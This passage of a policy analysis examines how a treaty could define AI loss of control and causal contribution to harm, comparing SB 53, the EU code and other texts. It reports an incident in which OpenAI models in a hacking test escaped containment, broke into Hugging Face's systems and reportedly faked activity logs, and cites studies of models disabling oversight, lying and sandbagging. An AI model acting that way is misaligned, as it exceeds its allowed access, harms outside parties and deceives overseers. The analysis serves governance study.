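Two governments can both promise that humans will keep control of AI and still disagree about an escaped agent like E, because control comes in degrees. A company may be able to switch a model off but not change how it behaves. It may be able to stop the copies on its own servers but not those that other people have downloaded. Regaining control may take a minute or a month. A drafter has to choose a cutoff on each of these scales, and no scale has an obvious one.

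Drafters cannot use harm as the test for loss of control, because people can lose control of a system that hurts nobody. An agent that spends a week inside other companies' computers without damaging anything is a worse sign for the future than a factory robot that breaks a worker's arm because of a loose cable. Drafters also cannot require a human decision behind every action, because people can delegate control without losing it. A spam filter deletes messages that nobody has read, and an autopilot flies an airliner for hours while the pilot remains able to take over.

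### Existing wordings

American drafters have written loss of control into SB 53 (archived by AGORA) and two bills before the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code must assess loss of control as one of four named risks, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Bengio and colleagues wrote their definition for a scientific survey.

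| Text | Who loses control | Over what | For how long | Harm required | Intent required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Developer or user | A frontier model | Not stated | Risk of mass casualties or damage | No, but the model must be "evading" control |
| SB 53, incident report | Not stated | A frontier model | Not stated | Death or bodily injury | No |
| FRONTIER Act, incident report | Not stated | A frontier model | Not stated | None | No |
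| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer or operator | A system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Not stated | None | No, but the system must pursue an unintended goal |
| EU code of practice | Humans | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Not stated | Not in this wording, but the risk must be systemic | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | Everyone | One or more general-purpose systems | Until regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | None | No |

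SB 53 refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Including "or user" is a problem because a model that refuses to help a user build a bomb, as its developer trained it to do, has in a sense evaded the user's control. The law's casualty threshold excludes most such absurd cases, but a treaty that copied the phrase without the threshold would include them. "Evading" also implies that the model acts to escape control, so it doesn't describe a malfunctioning system that engineers cannot stop because the switch is broken.

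The FRONTIER Act's incident list includes "Loss of control of such model" but doesn't define it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared an earlier draft of the federal rules with the state laws. That draft also dropped the requirement of actual harm, but it left out deception by a model, which the July bill put back. The missing definition is tolerable only because a loss of control triggers a report rather than a ban.

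The EU code describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The word "reliably" includes partial loss of control, so a model that obeys nine instructions out of ten might qualify. To limit this breadth, the code includes a rule that signatories should, in cases of doubt, interpret the list of risks in light of the probability and severity of harm. An official can use this rule to exclude trivial cases, but only if the official has the authority to interpret the list.

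Bengio and colleagues set the strictest test, which deliberately excludes AI systems that merely behave in unintended ways. It also excludes what they call passive loss of control, in which people's heavy reliance on AI undermines their own authority. A treaty would probably have to exclude this too, since it can't be traced to a single operator or moment. Their definition describes well what a treaty should prevent, but it would make a poor trigger for action because the parties can do little once control is impossible to regain.

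### A scale of severity

Drafters could define several grades of loss of control instead of a single threshold. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, grades cases by severity and persistence. The lowest grade, "deviation", covers unwanted behaviour with limited consequences. "Bounded" loss of control is much more serious, but people can still contain it. "Strict" loss of control is the grade that people cannot end. A treaty could require reports of deviation, an emergency response to bounded loss of control, and measures to prevent strict loss of control.

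The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act suggests measures matched to the severity and immediacy of the risk, from slowing a system down, through disabling one of its abilities or suspending it, to shutting it down. It doesn't specify which risks call for which measure. Two governments could therefore agree on this range of measures and still disagree in every case about which one to use, although they would have options between doing nothing and a full shutdown.

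### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, during a test. OpenAI (2026) gave its first account on 21 July, and a longer technical report from OpenAI provided most of the dates. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack. It had switched off safeguards that would have limited their performance, and the test environment was meant to keep them off the internet. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, which was responsible for most of the activity.

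| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that OpenAI need not stop the test run |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
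| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

OpenAI describes the models' actions as unintended and a by-product of looking for the test's answers in order to solve it. It later deactivated and encrypted the prototype. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

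People disagreed about whether OpenAI's hacking incident was a loss of control. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes a commentator who thought the incident should make people take loss of control seriously. The OECD incident monitor's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes a clear failure of control and containment, in a label that an AI system wrote. A critic quoted by Common Dreams rejected the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control", and attributed the incident to a faulty reward on a task that people had assigned. Both sides can be right about the facts, because the models were doing their assigned task and their developer did not know where they were doing it.

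California's SB 53 did not require a report. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had already examined the law's four kinds of reportable incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth requires that the model deceived its developer to subvert controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

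Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met and the third was the hardest to satisfy. They wrote before the evaluation group METR reported, according to Mission Local, that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive but does little to show that the third condition was met. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking.

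The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, since it applies even when no one is injured. But OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control because it could have ended the run at any time, and the bill has no definition that would rebut this. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, besides the dispute over whether the episode counted as structured testing, OpenAI could have argued that the agents pursued exactly the goal it had set, though by forbidden means. The government could have replied that the bill lists altering safety restrictions and subverting monitoring as examples of a loss-of-control scenario. A treaty could avoid this argument by referring to the limits an operator has set for a system instead of the system's goals.

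The EU wording fits the facts better, because OpenAI had lost the ability to direct its agents reliably. But the code may not cover the prototype, since it applies to providers of advanced models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, nobody lost control, because OpenAI began containing the agents a day after it noticed them.

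### An event, a property or a duty

A clause on loss of control can describe an event (control was lost), a property (the system would resist correction) or a duty (the operator must always be able to stop the system). Existing texts often mix these three types, which differ greatly in what an inspector can check.

An event leaves traces, some of them on machines the operator doesn't own. Hugging Face, for example, found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Still, most of the evidence is in the operator's own records, which the system may have tampered with. The EU code addresses this sensibly. Its signatories recognise that they have to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, because it may be lost by the time they notice an incident. They also recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. An event clause also shares the main weakness of waiting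 for harm, since it applies only after the event.

A system's tendency to evade human control exists before any incident, and it is closest to what people fear. But it concerns what the system would do in circumstances that may never have arisen. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models that were told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. An inspector who sees no such behaviour has learned little, as with tests of ability. Penalising the behaviour can also produce models that evade monitoring instead of giving up the behaviour.

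If drafters do want to name a property, they can follow the same survey, which defines deception and similar capabilities only by a system's observable outputs and their effects. Deception, for example, is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which an inspector can look for without determining the system's goals.

A duty is the easiest of the three to verify, because an inspector can arrive unannounced, choose a system and tell the operator to stop it. If an operator's shutdown procedure fails one time in ten, the chance that 22 independent drills all succeed is 0.9^22, or about 10 per cent, so the inspector would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding the fault. The result of a drill depends mostly on power switches, network connections and an accurate record of where each copy is running. If the switch works from outside the system, the test doesn't depend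 on how the model responds.

Legislators have come close to imposing such a duty several times. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have required a kill switch. A committee version of SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law requires neither a kill switch nor this disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. However, it mandates an audit only after an emergency order, to check that the company obeyed. A treaty should require tests of the switch before an emergency. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill had not passed by late November, when its sponsor was pressing for a vote before the new Congress.

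The Hugging Face incident shows the largest gap in a duty of this kind. OpenAI had the means to stop its agents. On 27 June its staff saw an alert and judged that they didn't need to stop the run. Three weeks later, the company took six days to notice an intrusion that had already ended. Even a perfect means of stopping the agents would not have changed the outcome, so the duty has to include detection.

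It also fails once copies are out of the operator's reach, because an operator can pass every drill and still be unable to stop a copy that was stolen, or downloaded when the weights were public. Dependence is another difficulty. If hospitals or a power grid rely on a system, its operator may have a working switch that nobody dares to use. For this reason, the AI Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and suggests moving to a backup system or an earlier version.

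Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Agreeing on these points is harder between states, because a government that could order a rival's systems shut down could use that power as a weapon. A treaty could avoid this problem by requiring only that each operator be able to stop its own systems, and leaving the decision to the operator and its government.

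### An illustrative clause

The clause below is invented. It combines a duty, which inspectors can test in advance, with an event that triggers a report.

> 1. The operator of a covered AI system shall set written limits on what the system may do. The operator shall at all times be able to detect actions outside those limits, and to stop every copy that the operator runs or the system makes within one hour.
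> 2. A loss of control occurs when a covered AI system acts outside its limits, either on equipment whose owner has not agreed or against an attempt to correct or stop it, and the operator does not stop it within one hour of the first such action. It does not matter whether anyone intended this or suffered harm. The operator shall report the loss of control.
> 3. An operator may not satisfy paragraph 1 by setting no limits or by giving up the ability to stop the system.

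The meaning of "covered" would depend on a compute or capability threshold set elsewhere in the treaty. Without that threshold, the clause would apply even to robot vacuum cleaners. The limits must be written down before the system runs, or an operator could claim afterwards that it had allowed everything the system did. The one-hour figure is a placeholder.

E, the agent that left its test environment, comes under paragraph 2 if it is still active in the outside system after an hour. An intrusion that an engineer closes within a minute does not. The one-hour limit thus separates a warning of catastrophe from an ordinary security fault without counting injuries. OpenAI began containment nine days after the compromise of Hugging Face started, well past the limit. The hour starts at the system's first action, not when someone discovers it, so an operator can't gain time by failing to monitor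 the system. An hour may still be too long, since KQED reports that the campaign against Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, is one of the clearest examples of lost control in the everyday sense. The person who released the Morris worm in 1988 could not call it back after it spread across the early internet. The clause excludes the Morris worm because it was not an AI system, and criminal law already deals with it. Anyone who released a worm driven by a covered model would breach paragraph 1 immediately, because they could not stop the copies it made.

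The clause allows ordinary delegation to an automated trading system, which may place thousands of orders a second without human approval, as long as the system keeps to its limits and the firm can halt it. Faults are harder to handle. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes while staff struggled to find the cause. Even if a covered model had placed those orders, paragraph 2 would not apply, because the exchanges had agreed to receive orders from the firm and the episode ended within the hour. That is probably right for one broker's loss, but paragraph 2 would also not cover a fault that brought down a whole financial system in 45 minutes, so the treaty would need a harm trigger for it.

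Most of the existing wordings do not cover a military system that its operators chose to leave unsupervised, because the operators gave up control deliberately. SB 53 requires the system to evade control, which this one does not do. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition does not fit either, because the system pursues the goal its operators intended. Paragraph 2 does not apply while the system stays within its limits, but paragraphs 1 and 3 do, because they require the operator to keep the ability to stop it.

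Armed forces would object that they cannot reach a submarine or a jammed drone within an hour. Drafters could accept a mechanism that shuts the system down at a set time or boundary, so that a human decision still limits it when nobody is watching. States would rarely let inspectors run drills on weapons in service, so compliance would depend largely on declarations. If states insisted on exempting their armed forces from paragraph 3, the treaty would let them deliberately give up control of an AI system, even though it would forbid them to lose control by accident.

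## How much an AI must contribute to the harm

If an agent escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers, the AI system has done the damage itself. Misuse is harder to assess, because an AI model supplies only part of what an attack needs. People who want to spread a disease also need equipment, materials, somewhere to work and a lot of knowledge that anyone can find in a library. If they also ask a chatbot a few questions, a treaty on systems that "cause" a catastrophe probably wouldn't cover the chatbot, but one on systems that "contribute" to a catastrophe might. Drafters have to decide how much help counts and what to compare it with, and the second decision may matter even more.

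### Four standards of causation

Suppose four people release a pathogen. One trained as a biologist, another paid for the equipment, a published paper described the organism, and a chatbot found a mistake in their plan. Courts have developed standards of differing strictness for cases like this, where several people or things contribute to one injury.

| Standard, strictest first | What it requires | Does the chatbot meet it? |
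|---|---|---|
| Sole cause | Nothing else brought about the harm | No |
| But-for cause | The harm would not have happened without it | Only if nobody in the group would have found the mistake |
| Substantial factor | It was important enough to count as one of the causes | Probably, if the mistake would have ruined the plan |
| Material contribution | It added more than a trivial amount | Yes, and so did the published paper |

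A treaty that required AI to be the sole cause of harm would cover only accidents and escaped agents, because people who misuse a tool in an attack are also a cause of it. Many legal systems usually start with the but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that each would have destroyed alone, so neither is a but-for cause. The same problem increasingly arises with AI models. If attackers could have got the same help from any of six chatbots, none of the six was necessary, and each new competing chatbot makes it harder to blame any developer under this test.

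American courts developed the substantial-factor test largely for cases like the two fires. English courts have used material contribution for workers who breathed harmful dust from more than one source, where nobody could show which dust did the damage. Usage varies between countries, and some courts barely distinguish the last two standards, so a treaty shouldn't adopt either phrase without defining it.

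### California's two wordings

California bills have used two of these phrases. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which was vetoed, covered critical harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model. The governor set up a group of experts as part of the veto, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and SB 53 followed their report. The definition in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) covers a risk that a developer's conduct will "materially contribute" to the harm. Enabling a harm means making it possible, which is close to the but-for test, while a contribution can be much smaller.

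SB 53 does not define "materially," but it requires that the developer's own conduct contribute to the harm and that the model do one of the things the law lists, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon. If thieves copied a badly guarded model and used it in an attack, the developer's contribution would be storing the model carelessly. A chatbot that translated a shopping list for the attackers would not qualify, even if the translation helped them.

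SB 53 has looser wording than SB 1047, and it also imposes lighter duties, mostly requiring developers to publish and report information. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general sue. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that an amendment requested by Anthropic limited those suits to cases where critical harm was imminent or had already occurred.

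SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude information that is already public, but they use different tests. SB 1047 excluded information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. A LessWrong post, *My takes on SB 1047*, objected that a developer could therefore be liable for repeating published information that an ordinary person could not have obtained. A specialist journal article might be an example. SB 53 drops the ordinary-person test and instead requires the information to be public "in a substantially similar form". This exclusion covers a model's output when it repeats a textbook page, but probably not when it assembles facts from forty papers into a usable plan, because nobody had published the plan.

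SB 1047 and SB 53 also differ on whether other AI models count as public sources. SB 1047 excluded only covered models, those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, and their derivatives. A developer could therefore have cited a smaller open-weight model that gave the same answer as a public source. SB 53 excludes every foundation model, meaning any model trained on broad data for general use, whatever its size, so a developer can't use a rival's foundation model as a defence. It might still cite C, the invented biological design model, which is too specialised to be a foundation model.

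SB 53's version still has two gaps. First, the exclusion depends on where information came from. Models write a growing share of the web's text, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a given page is a source "other than a foundation model". Second, the exclusion applies only to information. An agent that carries out a step for the attackers has given them labour, so it would be no defence that a textbook describes the step.

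### The International Court of Justice's test

A treaty binds states, so a claim for compensation would depend on a state's conduct, such as its failure to inspect a developer whose model later helped an attacker. *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022) shows how the International Court of Justice might approach such a claim. In that judgment, the court decided what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its part in the war of 1998 to 2003.

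Congo wanted a but-for test, under which Uganda would pay for all damage that would not have happened without its unlawful acts, even damage done by armed groups. Uganda replied that meeting this test was not enough to establish a causal link. The court required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, and said the required link may vary with the rule broken and the nature and extent of the injury. It also held that other causes do not by themselves free a state from paying. Depending on the situation, one of several wrongdoers may have to pay for everything, or they may share the cost.

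The court held Uganda to a stricter standard in Ituri, a district it had occupied, than in the rest of Congo, where it had supported rebels without controlling them. As the occupier, Uganda had a duty to stop others from committing abuses in Ituri, so it owed reparation for all damage from the conflict there unless it proved that its own failure had not caused a particular injury. Elsewhere, Congo generally had to prove its case, and the court examined each kind of damage to see whether Uganda's support was a direct and certain enough cause. The court rejected Congo's claim that Uganda should pay for 45 per cent of all the war damage, saying the claim had "no basis in law or in fact", and dismissed a claim for harm to the wider economy. It awarded $325 million in total, while Congo had asked for more than $4 billion for deaths and injuries alone.

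A treaty could place the burden of proof on whoever controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers has records of what users asked and can cut them off, so it is better placed than the victims to show what the model did. SB 1047 would also have helped by requiring developers to take reasonable care that harms could be reliably attributed to their models. SB 53 has no such duty. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the records and the control, so under this approach it might face a lighter burden than a more careful competitor. Drafters would have to prevent that by keeping the developer answerable for publishing the weights.

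### Three baselines

Courts ask the but-for question about one past event, but a definition that applies before any harm requires asking it about attacks that have not happened. Researchers do this by measuring marginal uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that "uplift" usually means a change in human ability or performance attributable to AI access, and that the gain may be harmful or beneficial.

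"Already" can refer to at least three situations. A tester can compare people who use the model with people who have no AI, people who have a search engine, or people who have models that other developers have released. The first comparison is the most stable, because the world without AI changes only as fast as ordinary knowledge spreads. The second used to be almost the same as the first, but search engines now answer many questions with AI summaries, which testers have to block if they want a comparison without AI. The third changes whenever another developer releases a model.

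Whether the treaty measures an AI's contribution as marginal uplift over released models can decide a case on its own. Model B, a small model distilled from model A, can do nothing that A could not. If A is already available, B provides no marginal uplift, even though it can run on hardware that no inspector would notice.

### Five small steps

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker with certain resources has a 1 per cent chance of success without AI, and that a treaty counts an AI system's help as material if it raises that chance by at least one percentage point. Five developers then release models one after another.

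| Best model available | Attacker's chance of success | Added over the previous model | Added over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | – | – |
| Model 1 | 1.8% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Model 2 | 2.6% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Model 3 | 3.4% | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Model 4 | 4.2% | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Model 5 | 5.0% | 0.8 points | 4.0 points |

None of the five models is material when compared with those already released, but together they make success five times as likely. If 100 such attackers tried, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from one to five. If each model is instead compared with no AI, every one from the second onwards is material. Lowering the threshold to half a point would catch these five, but developers could respond with smaller, more frequent releases.

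The developer of model 5 could fairly reply that if model 4 is open-weight and nobody can recall it, banning model 5 prevents only the last 0.8 points, so it seems unjust to blame model 5 for all four points. This is a good argument about what a ban on one model would achieve, but it is a poor guide to what the treaty should cover, because the developers of models 2, 3 and 4 could each have said the same thing. It also fails if the earlier models run only on their developers' servers, where a treaty could restrict all of them together.

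Another problem with using released models as the baseline is that if one company broke the treaty by publishing a dangerous model, it would raise the baseline and make similar models lawful for everyone else. A treaty that used this baseline would at least have to disregard models released in breach.

Some developers already assess their models by how much they add to the risk from existing ones. In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model, with a report. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates the model's risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry, cyber offence and loss of control, meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61 per cent, the highest of 13 models, against a reference score of 31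 per cent for human experts. Four other models scored between 60 and 61 per cent, so Beam added almost nothing to what was available. Beam also refused more high-risk biology requests than most of the other models. The assessment may well be right by this measure, but the next developer can now use Beam as the baseline for its own model.

### What the trials have found

Four recent controlled trials tested how much AI helps novices with biological tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one conducted in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks that modelled parts of virus production, using a harmless virus. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models with some safeguards switched off. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico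 Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks done entirely on a computer.

Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a model that Amazon had not yet released or ordinary internet search. The results are in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, on a written plan.

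| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result in biology | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | AI and internet, or internet only | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Pooled estimate of 1.4 times the success rate; 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 | AI, or internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |
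| Gupta and colleagues | 527, about 140 in biology | Amazon's model, or internet search | No material uplift | Experts judged plans that nobody carried out |
| Reflection AI | 20 | Beam, or Kimi K3 | Average score 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 | Not significant; 17 people scored zero |

AI seems to help novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also finds this pattern. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's organisers recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. Novices with access to models of that generation still mostly failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show careful hand movements.

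The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Participants with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and more of them succeeded at one basic task, although that difference just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models tested are also more than a year old, and current ones are much more capable.

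Reflection AI concluded that neither of its two models gives novices material help. The many scores of zero support this, but every participant used AI, so the trial could not measure what either model adds beyond a search engine. One participant earned about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's points. All four trials mostly tested people with little relevant training. An attacker who already has laboratory skills might gain more, because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions.

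### Could a treaty body use such results?

No existing treaty body could decide a case on this evidence, and a future one would find it more useful for classifying models than for explaining attacks. Gupta and colleagues come closest to a rule that such a body could adopt. They defined "material" in advance as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 per cent of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help. Only the radiological results met this threshold. Amazon then retrained the model, strengthened its filters, and reported that the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

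A rule fixed in advance keeps a developer from choosing a convenient definition after seeing the results, but this one would still miss a lot. Some of the scales were experts' estimates, from 0 to 100 per cent, of the chance that an attack would succeed. On those scales, a model had to add 10 percentage points to qualify, so one that raised the chance from 1 to 9 per cent would not. None of the five invented models would qualify either, even compared with no AI.

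The burden of proof would often decide the outcome. An accusing state that had to prove the models in the laboratory trial helped novices would lose, because the difference was not significant. Developers who had to show that their models did not double a novice's chance of success would also lose, because the interval runs up to 2.62. Bengio and colleagues noted that companies have added safeguards when tests could not rule out meaningful help, which in effect puts the burden on the companies. A treaty could also put the burden on developers for precautions that are easy to take, but not for bans.

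Trials are even less suited to deciding what caused a particular attack. If AI multiplies the chance of success by *R*, and never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, then a share of 1 − 1/*R* of the successful attacks would have failed without it. An *R* of 1.42, the more exact form of the laboratory estimate, gives 30 per cent. A court would need an *R* above 2 to say that AI was more likely than not a but-for cause. Even then, the estimate would be an average for novices in Massachusetts, and the court would learn far more about the four particular attackers from their chat records.

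Trials also lag behind new models. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A body that waited for a trial of each model would always be ruling on old ones. It could instead commission regular trials of the best available models and apply the results to every model of similar ability.

### Different standards for different duties

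The case for a strict standard is that almost everything contributes to an attack in some way, so a loose test would also cover search engines, journals, translation software and cloud storage. Open research would suffer most. A university that publishes a model for designing vaccines cannot monitor who downloads it, and its lawyers would advise against publishing if the university could be liable for any contribution to a later attack. A strict standard also gives governments fewer excuses to accuse rival countries' companies.

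A loose standard deals better with danger that builds up gradually or comes from several sources at once. Under a but-for test, if any of six chatbots could have given the same help, none of them counts as a cause, because the harm would have happened without it. If each new model is compared only with models already released, five small increases in danger never count, even when they add up to a large one. Both situations are probably normal in the AI market, where competitors reach similar abilities within months.

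Drafters can set different standards for different parts of the treaty. Before banning models of a given ability, the parties should have to show that those models would be a substantial factor in a catastrophe, compared with what people could do without any AI. Equivalent models should be counted together, so that none is exempt just because the others offer the same help. Requiring a substantial contribution keeps the ban from covering ordinary tools. The baseline should be updated as public knowledge grows, because otherwise a model could eventually be banned for repeating information found in textbooks.

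A reporting duty can be much looser. If investigators find that attackers used a model for a nontrivial task, its developer should report what it knows, even if the attackers could have succeeded without the model. A series of such reports might reveal a gradual rise in risk that no single trial could detect.

The International Court of Justice's test is a reasonable basis for compensation because it allows for several causes and can divide the compensation between them. The claimant would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between a state's breach and the harm, unless the state or its developer controlled the AI model and held the records. If they had deleted those records, they should have to prove that the model did not cause the harm.

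## Fine-tuned, distilled and merged models

An AI model used in an attack may be one that someone made from an existing model by fine-tuning, distillation or merging, and that no large developer released. A treaty with a compute threshold therefore needs a rule on how much of the original model's training compute to count towards the new one.

### How people make them

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the common approximation that training takes six operations per weight for each token of training data. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens of discharge letters therefore uses 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would take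 about three hours to do this.

To distil a model (the "teacher"), a developer sends it many prompts, keeps the best answers and trains a second model (the "student") to give similar ones. The developer needs only the teacher's answers, not its weights. The student can be a new model or an existing one, and training it takes little compute because the teacher has already produced the solutions.

In the simplest kind of merging, each weight in the new model is the average of the corresponding weights in two others. This usually works only if both were fine-tuned from the same base model. Merging two 70-billion-parameter models this way takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, which an H100 could do in less than a thousandth of a second, far less time than it takes to copy the file.

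A compute threshold for a single training run can miss fine-tuned, distilled and merged models. Fine-tuning may add only a millionth of the original compute, distillation into a new model restarts the compute count from zero, and merging involves no training run.

### How much ability passes on

When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published results on distillation. It had fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. R1, which is about twenty times larger, scored 79.8 per cent. Another model with 32 billion weights, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead of distillation, scored 47 per cent.

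If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained the student on them three times, the distillation needed about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP of new compute, less than a thousandth of what R1 took. Much of the student's ability also came from its base model, which had needed far more compute than the distillation. Mathematics may be an unusually easy skill to pass on, because a developer can check the teacher's answers automatically and discard the wrong ones.

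Merging can produce abilities that none of the original models had. In a paper published the same month, Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI combined a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics in English. The merged model solved 52 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems in Japanese, while none of the three originals solved more than 30 per cent. A treaty body whose tests found the originals harmless would still not know whether the merged model was harmless too.

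Fine-tuning is much better at removing a model's refusals than at adding knowledge the model never had, so the danger of a fine-tuned model depends heavily on its base model. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and it still performed worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered. By the end of 2026, the best open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones, so anyone who wants to modify a model has a strong base to start from.

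### What SB 53 and the EU count

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the text archived by AGORA. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP by splitting its training into stages. However, the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", and a company qualifies only if it has used, or intends to use, that much compute. Suppose one company trains and publishes a model using 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and another fine-tunes it using 10^25. The total, 1.05 × 10^26, is above the threshold, but on a natural reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used 10^26 itself.

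The EU guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the European Commission will enforce the AI Act, including who is responsible for a modified model. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version, with duties of its own, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this level.

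The consultation draft had used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The Commission changed it to a fraction of the original model's training compute to treat large and small models equally, since training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. That is fair to developers, but it lets people who modify the most powerful models use the most compute before they count as providers. Model A took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so a company could modify it with up to a third of that, 1.7 × 10^26, without counting as its provider under this test. That is more compute than SB 53's threshold for an entire frontier model. If the company doesn't know A's training compute and can't estimate it, its limit is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24, about fifty times lower than if it knew the figure.

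### New York's clause on distillation

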